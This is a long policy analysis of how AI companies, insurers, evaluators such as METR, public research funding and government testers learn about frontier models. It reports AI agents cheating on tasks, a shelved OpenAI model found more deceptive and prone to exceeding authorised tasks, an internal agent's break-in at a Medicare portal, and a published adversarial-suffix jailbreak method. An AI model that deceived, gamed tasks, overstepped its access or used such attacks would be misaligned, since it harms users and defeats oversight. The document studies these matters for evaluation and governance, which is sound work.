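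Google employed all the researchers and set the rules. One of its models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers. The researchers counted refusals as failures, which lowered only the scores of Anthropic's models, because no others refused. But counting refusals and other missing answers as correct would have swapped only three pairs of adjacent models in the ranking. OpenAI's models ranked first and second, and Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, ranked fifth. Watney's complaint that labs publicise the benchmarks on which they do well doesn't fit this case.

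Google published the scores but only about a fifth of the questions. Keeping the rest private stops developers from training their models on the answers, but it also stops outsiders from checking most of the test.

### A release that OpenAI called off

Finding a fault is of limited use if a company sells the model anyway. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

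This is probably the best evidence for the market-only view. OpenAI paid for the tests, applied its own standard and gave up a product launch in a close race, which the model of racing labs predicts a company will be tempted not to do. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short. The episode also followed months of bad publicity about OpenAI's agents, including over the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, and it is hard to know what the company would have done without that publicity.

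An executive who worries about reputation is responding to a market incentive, and in this case the incentive seems to have worked. The public heard about the decision, but outsiders could not compare OpenAI's standard with the one another lab would have applied to the same model.

### Evaluators from outside

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, got much more access to a developer than a customer could. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mainly to analyse data.

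METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is an example of the problem Arrow described, since using or showing information gives it away. METR could publish its broad conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But it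 says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

METR's word should be taken seriously because it has publicly contradicted Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey that provided little evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the next report, from August. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

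The public version of the August report said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader without METR's access would probably have imagined a lower figure.

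In October Anthropic went further and gave METR's team what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. These terms limit Anthropic more than those for the November assessment, which let it redact anything that was not already public.

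METR's work doesn't clearly support either side, because neither the government nor a customer paid for it. As a nonprofit, METR is closer to the non-commercial bodies that Arrow thought should fund research. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company they examine and do not depend on it for money, which rules out the simplest commercial arrangement, where the company pays for the audit. METR also needs a developer's permission to work inside the company. Companies that signed the White House accord in September have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but they still have a lot of room to choose whom they admit and what they show.

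Gray Swan, a security startup, takes a more commercial approach. In December 2026 it launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where it publishes the results of its own tests of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Both Gemini models come from Google, so a buyer would learn very little about a model's tendency to cheat from its brand alone.

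A public ranking presumably advertises a security company's skills, which would explain why a startup might publish one for free. It also helps buyers tell dependable systems from undependable ones, but they still have to judge whether Gray Swan's 25 scenarios are well chosen and resemble the work the agent will do.

### How an insurer would price a mistake

Trout and colleagues expect insurers to do much of what others want from government. Suppose a lender uses an AI model to check 50,000 mortgage applications a year. An insurer first needs to know how often the model makes a costly mistake and how much each one costs. If the model makes one such mistake in every 10,000 applications, at $20,000 each, the lender can expect five a year, costing $100,000 in total. The insurer adds its expenses, a profit and a margin for bad years, and might charge $150,000.

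Now suppose nobody has measured the error rate, and it could be as high as one in 1,000. The expected loss could then be $1 million, and a cautious insurer will set its premium to match. A lender that can prove the lower rate could save hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, so it will pay for a test or pick a model that someone has already tested.

The insurer can also set conditions, such as human review of every rejected application or a new test whenever the developer updates the model. When claims come in, it compares them with its forecast. After several years of doing this across hundreds of lenders, it would know which tests predict losses, which no lender could have learned alone. The insurer would have paid for this work out of premiums.

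Insurers have supported safety standards and testing in other industries. CSIS notes that fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and that its codes still shape American building rules. Car insurers funded an institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades. A few insurers are starting to do the same for AI. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance. Before offering cover, Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they manage their AI systems.

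Most of these policies pay out no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer, while lawsuits over AI already run into billions. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests.

Insurers cannot see which models their customers use, what they use them for or whether the promised controls exist. They therefore risk attracting the customers with the worst systems, and they cannot tell whether a customer has become careless after buying cover. The insurer Mosaic told the Financial Times that the technology was too much of a "black box" to establish liability, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

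Supporters of the market-only view can reasonably reply that a company that loses its cover has a new reason to pay for tests that would win it back, so insurers' retreat could start a market for tests. But that market may take a long time to develop. According to CSIS, cyber insurance needed about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. Frontier models change every few months, so an insurer's past claims may involve models that its customers have already replaced.

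When many customers rely on the same model, one fault can affect them all at once, and more data would not remove that risk. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are unrelated, claims will exceed $18 million less than once in a hundred years. If the customers all use one model and fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now needs access to $1 billion to cover its claims if the fault occurs.

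Financial markets might supply some of that money through catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell bonds to investors and hold their money in safe assets. In normal years, the developer would pay the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a disaster defined in the contract occurred, the investors' money would go towards the losses. Investors would therefore have a reason to pay for research into how likely the disaster was before buying, but they would start with the same thin data as the insurers.

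Trout (2024) instead proposed a government programme that would cover AI disasters directly and charge developers according to their risk. Officials would need to know a lot about frontier models to set those charges, so even this advocate of insurance relies on a well-informed government for the largest risks.

### Audits in exchange for protection

Insurance also depends on the courts, because developers have little to insure if nobody can make them pay for harm. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that insurers cannot price AI risk until the government sets clear liability rules.

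Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that lawsuits are a good way to set standards for developers. Most cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so courts rarely establish what went wrong. People with no particular expertise decide the cases that reach trial, and victims' lawyers tend to pursue the company with the most money, which may not be the one most at fault. If liability is meant to produce knowledge, settlements are the biggest problem, because a developer's rivals and customers may learn almost nothing from a case it settles, even if the developer learns a lot.

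Ball would let developers trade audits for legal protection. A legislature would create a commission to license private bodies that are technically skilled and independent of the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards, and a developer could choose one, meet its standards and accept an annual audit. In return, people harmed by somebody's misuse of the developer's model could no longer sue the developer for damages. If a criminal used a certified model to commit fraud, the victims could still pursue the criminal.

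A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the protection. The protection also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model. Ball gives the example of an internal system that escapes and injures outsiders, so a break-in like the one at the Medicare portal would not be covered.

Ball doesn't claim to know that his system would work better than ordinary liability. Because joining is voluntary, developers could compare the two, which he calls "a kind of market test". The comparison would show which system developers prefer, but not which is better for people harmed by the developers' products, who have no say in the choice.

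AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* states the most serious objection in its title. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor that finds too many faults may lose customers. Ball anticipated this and proposed a severe penalty. Suppose developers A and B both use the most lenient certifier, and one of B's models then causes major harm. The commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and A loses its legal protection along with B. A therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

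This penalty should work if a lax certifier has only a few clients. If it had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose every large developer to lawsuits at once, and a commission might well hesitate to do that. Developers could therefore gain some safety by all choosing the same certifier. The penalty also does little until something goes badly wrong or an official notices that the audits are poor.

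AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer loses its own money if it overlooks a fault, so it has a much stronger reason to be strict than an auditor does. However, this requires insurers who can price the risk of frontier models, and at the moment insurers are mostly trying to avoid that risk. The two designs also conflict, because the more legal protection a certificate provides, the less liability developers have to insure and the less reason insurers have to test their models.

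Legislators have begun trying weaker versions. Connecticut enacted a pilot in 2026 under which a state department may approve up to five private verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. A bill in Ohio would make courts presume that a verified developer took reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. California's SB 813, which would have offered a shield from liability, failed. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit behind that bill, when he wrote his proposal, and Freedman is the nonprofit's chief executive.

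### Private regulators under public licence

Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, a government decides what it wants to achieve, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars or a limit on fraudulent transactions. It then licenses private regulators that can show they have a way to achieve it. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch if another is cheaper or better. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the plan would regulate.

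Competition between private regulators is supposed to produce better ways of checking AI systems. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, a private regulator of banks builds its own machine-learning tools and requires each bank to let it sample transactions automatically. If the tools catch more fraud with less disruption, banks will prefer that regulator and the others will have to improve. Hadfield and Clark think such tools are essential and "unlikely to be built in the public sector". A successful regulator could also get licences in several countries and spread the cost of its research across them.

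Without public oversight, this competition could easily favour lax regulators. A bank wants a regulator that is cheap and undemanding, and has no obvious reason to care whether the regulator catches fraud against other people. The government has to give the bank a reason by measuring regulators' results and removing the licences of those that miss their targets. It would need to know less than if it wrote all the technical rules itself, but it would still have to recognise a regulator doing a bad job.

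Officials can judge private regulators by results when failures are common and easy to count. They can compare fraud rates or car accidents without understanding how a model works. Rare disasters make this much harder. If no client of five regulators has caused a serious biological incident, officials cannot tell whether all five regulators are good or the weakest has been lucky. They would have to assess the regulators' tests, which would require people who understand frontier models. Private regulators would therefore do the least to reduce the need for government understanding in the cases where markets already have the most trouble.

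Hadfield and Freedman largely accept this. They argue that private bodies have been good at technical coordination. American railway companies, for instance, agreed on standard time zones and signalling. But where an industry needed more than coordination, the private body usually relied on public authority. The organisation that oversees American stockbrokers is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and private fire codes are binding because states adopt them into law.

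### What rivals may tell each other

Much of what developers learn would be more useful if their rivals knew it too. The leading American labs can already share it through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that works with them. Its tasks are to establish good practice in safety and security, promote the science of AI, and help labs and researchers exchange information.

Antitrust law limits what they can discuss. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, companies can lawfully use the forum to talk about standards and evaluation methods. They would risk breaking the law if they agreed on whether to release models with certain capabilities, or told each other about future products, launch dates and expected capabilities. The limits make sense because if two labs each knew that the other would release nothing until spring, both could take their time, and customers would wait longer for better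 models.

Before companies could rely on the antitrust defence in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the attorney general would have to consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and consider whether existing arrangements, including the forum, were already enough. They are clearly not enough for an agreement to hold back dangerous models, but they may well be enough for sharing test methods, so section 708 would probably add little to what anyone understands about the models.

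An agreement under section 708 would also leave the commercial reasons for secrecy in place. Google did not publish all its test questions because it wanted to protect its test, and Anthropic did not let METR print its evidence because it did not want to help its competitors. Antitrust law did not prevent either disclosure. The agreement would be voluntary, so a company could still keep its most valuable findings to itself.

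A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) is meant to change that motive. Every developer would have to pay for part of the damage when one of them caused a catastrophe, so each would want the others to be careful and would have a reason to share safety research. Competing firms can manage such an arrangement, as many of the largest American law firms do by jointly owning the insurers that cover them. But AI developers who insured one another would want to know what their rivals were about to release, and antitrust lawyers tell them not to exchange that information.

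## How public research money produces knowledge about AI systems

University researchers have less reason than companies to hide what they learn, because they build their careers on publishing. In the United States, much of their AI research funding comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the lead federal agency for computer science. Congress sets NSF's budget, and NSF staff announce a programme on a broad topic. Researchers propose specific questions, other scientists judge the proposals, and NSF sends the money to the winners' universities. Anyone in the world can usually read the results.

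Officials therefore choose the topic and let scientists decide which questions to study. This works well when officials don't know what to ask, but less well when an agency needs a particular answer by a deadline. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gives its programme managers more control. They set a technical goal and pay teams to reach it.

### What some of the money has bought

For their 2023 paper *Embers of Autoregression*, Princeton University researchers led by R. Thomas McCoy used grants from NSF and the Office of Naval Research to look for tasks on which language models would fail. Developers train these models mainly to predict the next word in a text. McCoy's team reasoned that such a model might do better when the right answer is a likely string of words, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task.

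One of their tests used a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet. Decoding it takes the same steps whatever the message is. OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were likely word sequences, but only 13% of unlikely ones. A year later the group tested o1, an OpenAI model built to reason at length. The scores rose to 92% and 47%, but the gap remained. A buyer who tried either model only on ordinary text would have thought it more dependable than it was.

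A team led from Carnegie Mellon University, also with money from NSF and military research agencies, studied how to make chatbots stop refusing harmful requests. They wrote a program that kept altering a string of characters until adding it to a request made two freely downloadable models comply. Then they tried the strings on companies' closed models. At its most successful, the attack worked nearly nine times in ten on GPT-3.5, about half the time on GPT-4 and two-thirds of the time on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. The team published its method, so attackers as well as developers learned of a weakness that many models shared.

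Companies replaced all of these models long ago. The percentages are now history, although the methods still work as ways of looking for faults.

Public research can also take decades to produce useful results. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Andrew Barto, who shared computing's highest prize for his early, NSF-funded work on reinforcement learning, a way of training systems by rewarding success. Every major AI system now depends on the technique. The example is a good argument for public science, but a weaker one for the claim that national leadership in AI depends on government understanding of frontier systems. Reinforcement learning made models more capable without explaining how they work, and Chinese developers use it as freely as American ones.

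### Lending computers instead of giving money

Researchers who win time on NAIRR get equipment and services rather than cash. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) lists computing power, data, models, software, teaching tools and places to test systems. NSF started the NAIRR pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. The Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* puts the federal money at $30 million. Microsoft added $20 million in cloud credits, and Nvidia added $30 million in support, most of it computing time.

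The pilot grew quickly. It had served just over 400 research teams and educators after 18 months. Frazier and Rozenshtein counted more than 600 projects over two years, and in September 2026 NSF reported more than 800. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives a total of about 900 teams and educators across all 50 states.

The $80 million from the government, Microsoft and Nvidia comes to less than $90,000 for each of the 900, though the real average is higher because other partners also contributed. GPT-4 alone reportedly cost over $100 million to develop.

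Frazier and Rozenshtein say that NAIRR meets only a fraction of the demand. That is plausible, though people ask for more of anything that is free. The number of good projects NAIRR turned away, and what the accepted ones discovered, would be more informative. NSF reports totals for projects, teams and states rather than findings.

Many projects supported by the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) are not about understanding AI. Only one of NAIRR's four goals concerns interpretability, security and trust. The others are faster scientific discovery, a better-trained workforce and wider use of computing resources. A biologist may use NAIRR to study proteins, for example, without learning anything about why a frontier model makes mistakes.

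The programme is becoming permanent on a much smaller budget than its planners wanted. A White House-led task force asked Congress in 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). That is about $430 million a year. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, for an operations centre at the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

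The centre will run a single website for users, coordinate the organisations that lend resources, and train researchers. Under NSF's terms it may not do research, buy the computers that researchers use, or run competitions to choose new resources. The centre gives NAIRR a permanent staff, but any extra computing must come from elsewhere. Some may come from the $100 million programme of state and regional computing hubs that NSF announced in August 2026, though the hubs are meant for AI-assisted science generally.

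### The CREATE AI Act

Congress could make NAIRR more secure by passing the CREATE AI Act. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June 2026. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) listed no further action by early September, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Frazier and Rozenshtein expect the bill to increase NAIRR's funding, but the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) authorises no sum. It also requires the NSF director to establish NAIRR only if the director judges the pilot a success. Passing it would make the programme harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

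Researchers, teachers and students at American universities and nonprofits could use NAIRR, as could federal agencies and small businesses that have received federal funding. Some access would be free, and heavier users might have to pay. The operator would have to make NAIRR's resources available to agencies and Congress so that officials can learn about AI. That provision is unusual because it aims to inform officials themselves, as well as to support research that the government pays others to do. The bill would not require any AI company to lend a model.

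### Why the big ratios prove little

Public spending on AI research appears to be far below private spending. It has also fallen short of the targets proposed by the National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 urged Congress to double non-defence AI research spending every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts fiscal 2025 spending at roughly $3.3 billion, about a fifth of that year's $16 billion target. If spending stayed level in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, it was about a tenth of the final target.

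Even the $3.3 billion is approximate. According to SCSP (2024), a think tank concerned with technological competition, agencies have no standard way of reporting their AI spending, and Congress's frequent temporary budgets make the money harder to track.

The $32 billion was a recommendation, and falling short of it does not prove that valuable research went undone. NSCAI's *Winning the Technology Competition* complained that commercial agendas were concentrating AI heavily in one discipline, machine learning. Companies' focus on machine learning has since produced every frontier model, but also systems that nobody can fully explain. The commission may therefore have been right to worry about how narrow the research was, if not about its commercial prospects.

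Frazier and Rozenshtein also quote an estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, that the private sector invests about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to NAIRR. They do not give the totals behind it, and the ratio depends heavily on what is counted. Private investment in 2024 was about $109 billion, or roughly $3,600 for every dollar of the pilot's $30 million in federal money. Adding Microsoft's and Nvidia's $50 million to NAIRR's side lowers the ratio to about $1,400 to $1. A ratio of $23,000 to $1 would require $690 billion in private investment against the $30 million, so the estimate presumably includes a later year and a lot of construction.

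Most of the private money buys data centres, chips and electricity to train models and run them for customers. If companies doubled their spending on data centres next year, the ratio of private to public spending would rise, but no research question would become more worth studying. Hospitals spend far more on buildings and wages than universities spend on medical research, and few people would conclude from this alone that medical research needs more money.

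Comparisons of government spending can also mislead because they leave out private investment. The Aspen Institute (2024) objected to politicians who warned that China would overtake the United States because its government spent more on AI. From 2013 to 2022, American AI start-ups raised $213 billion in venture capital and Chinese ones $82 billion. Private money counts toward building the most capable models, but these totals show much less about who pays for research that no company can sell.

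CSIS argues that public and private research complement each other, because public money usually pays for early ideas and companies turn them into products. The broader evidence on whether public funding crowds out private research mostly supports this. CNAS's *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) is more specific about where federal money should go, and includes research that companies have no commercial reason to prioritise or publish. Publication matters because a company may already know the answer. A public study that repeats the company's work can still be useful to everyone outside it, though it would be cheaper for the company to publish.

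### How much goes to interpretability and robustness

What the government spends its AI budget on matters more here than the budget's size. *Trust Issues*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, estimated how NSF's computing directorate divided its AI grants in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The researchers used keywords to find about 1,000 grants a year, drew 100 at random from each year, and sorted them by reading their titles and abstracts.

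About 6% of the AI money went to robustness, meaning research on keeping systems dependable in unfamiliar conditions or under attack, and about 2% went to interpretability. Research on trustworthy AI, which also includes fairness and privacy, received 10% to 15% in total. NSF as a whole was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI, so if the same shares held across the agency, robustness received about $48 million a year and interpretability about $16 million.

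These numbers are uncertain because the keyword search was deliberately broad and many of the 100 grants in each sample had nothing to do with AI. The 2% could rest on one or two grants a year. The sample also ends in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The data show that interpretability was a minor interest at NSF then, but they are a poor guide to what the agency funds in 2026.

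Whether 2% is too small a share for interpretability research depends on what researchers could do with the next $10 million. If they had no good ideas for spending it, 2% would be enough.

### What 53 specialists would fund

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them, mostly people who had written important papers in those areas. Only 53 did, between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose areas they knew and rated about five on average.

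The specialists gave each area two scores from 1 to 5. The importance score measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability score measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

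| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
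| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Too few people rated each area for the order to mean much. If one of the three people who gave the top area full marks for importance had given it a 4, that area would have dropped to third. O'Brien and colleagues left out areas with two or fewer ratings and advise readers to treat the results as a rough guide. Oversight of agents, with nine raters, is probably the safest pick.

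All but one of the 53 people rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal to funders. It is some evidence that researchers have ideas they are ready to pursue, but these people were mostly judging their own fields, and most scientists think another $10 million for their field would achieve something.

The least encouraging result for Frazier and Rozenshtein is that the specialists rated eight areas as highly important but unlikely to advance much with $10 million over two years. Some were security engineering, such as protecting models from theft. Others involved understanding models more deeply, by explaining how they reason and finding what they have learned but leave out of their answers. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas need larger programmes over several years. If they are right, modest grants will mostly produce better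 tests, and explanations of how models reason will take much longer.

The survey also covered disaster prevention, so research that scored high would not necessarily make a bank or hospital readier to use AI. A study of routine clerical errors might help deployment more, but it would score low on importance.

### Studying models that companies keep closed

Federal grantmaking is slow compared with AI development. NSF invited bids to run NAIRR's operations centre in September 2025 and announced the winner a year later. At the rate the Atlantic Council's commission counted, developers would have released about 27 new frontier models in that time. Academics may publish a careful study of a model just as its developer withdraws it.

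Publicly funded researchers don't build the models they most need to study. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that companies made over 90% of the notable models it tracked for 2025. Taufer and colleagues point out that large technology companies have little incentive to give resources to potential competitors. Many new researchers also leave academia, with 71% of new AI PhDs going to industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011.

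How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants to know. McCoy's team needed only to send questions to a model and read the answers, which any university can do on the day a model goes on sale. To explain an answer in terms of the model's internal workings, a researcher needs its weights, the numbers set during training, which companies rarely share with outsiders for their best models. To learn how training caused a fault, a researcher may also need the training data and earlier versions of the model. Outsiders cannot study systems that a company uses only internally, like the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, unless the company invites them.

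Academics can often work on open models instead, whose weights they can inspect and change. The Carnegie Mellon attack shows how useful this can be. The team developed it on two small open models, and it also worked on much larger closed ones. But it almost never worked on Claude 2, so a researcher who had tested only open models would have badly misjudged that model. Results from open models are useful starting points, but somebody has to check them on the closed model that a hospital or ministry will use.

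Public computing improves this kind of research, but it can't give researchers access to the inside of a model that its owner keeps closed. With more time on NAIRR, a team could study larger open models or train several versions of one to see which change causes a fault. CNAS calls the programme a crucial first step but admits that it has only a fraction of the leading companies' computing power.

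That takes an agreement with the owner. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) proposes a consortium led by DARPA and NSF. Companies would contribute access to their models and computing credits. In return, government-funded researchers would work on problems that hold back the companies' products, and the companies would see the results early and keep full commercial rights to them. The government could use the results for its own purposes. Kraprayoon, who also co-wrote the survey, thinks agencies could begin by moving 5% to 10% of existing AI research funds into security and dependability. On a $3.3 billion budget, that would be $165 million to $330 million a year.

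Kraprayoon wants public money to fund costly basic research, defence against foreign governments and work on dangers that arise when many agents interact. The companies would have good reason to join, which is the plan's strength but also its main problem, because a company offering its model in exchange for help will naturally prefer help with its sales. NSF and DARPA would have to choose the research questions themselves and insist on publication, or taxpayers could end up paying for product development.

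Some knowledge about AI systems is easier to gain outside the companies that build them. Klosowski notes that hospitals and universities can test whether a model works outside the setting where it was developed. A hospital may have years of records on a rare condition and good reasons not to send them to an AI company. He wants public agencies to fund projects in which institutions pool computing power and learn from one another's data without giving up control of it. Several hospitals could then run the newest model on their own patients' records and compare its mistakes, which the developer could not do without the hospitals' help.

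## How governments test frontier models themselves

Governments can also have their own staff test frontier models, so that officials learn about the models directly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it in Britain. Neither can make a company fix a model or hand one over, so both depend on developers for much of what they learn.

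### From access to action

Testers need the developer's permission to use a model before its release. After release, they can pay to use a closed model or download an open one without permission, but by then criminals can too. Developers can also give testers versions that customers never get. CAISI has tested American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models can do.

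Officials then choose which abilities to test. When the data company Scale AI began working with CAISSI, the government picked chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts wrote 600 questions about procedures that could make either a useful substance or a harmful one, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed the questions. Scale kept them private. About 30 frontier models scored roughly 50% on average, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose.

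Testers also need something to compare a score with. A model that gets 67% on chemistry questions may or may not help a beginner more than a textbook would. To find out, testers would have to give some beginners the model and others only the textbook.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no defenders, and the attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly defended companies.

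Finally, testers report their findings and somebody decides how to respond. The developer might fix a fault, or an agency might refuse to buy the model. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, says the centre has an agreement to test models for the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. Decision-makers can also ignore a test. The centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before export controls took it offline in June 2026, but Transformer reports that a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders decided the matter.

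### A Chinese model, test by test

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open model on 16 June 2026. It said the model was roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published by CAISI, as the centre was then called, shows how a government can check such a claim.

The testers downloaded the model and ran it on servers they controlled, so they did not need Z.ai's help. They first reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public tests to make sure they had set the model up correctly. Then they ran nine tests of ability. The table gives the scores in percent.

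| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
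| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Solve science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
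| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The mathematics tests are too easy to tell these models apart, but PortBench, a private test built by CAISI, separates them much better. GLM-5.2 came within 6 points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but scored 36 points lower on PortBench. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 on the public test, though the gap doesn't prove it, because the two tests also require different skills.

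Small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% on the 285 hacking puzzles, with a standard error of 2.9 points, so its true success rate probably lies between 34% and 45%. Opus 4.8's lead on that test is probably real. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by 2 points, with standard errors of about 5 points each, so their scores don't show which is better.

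To combine the tests, CAISI used a method from exam design called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI calculated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 sets of tasks. It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

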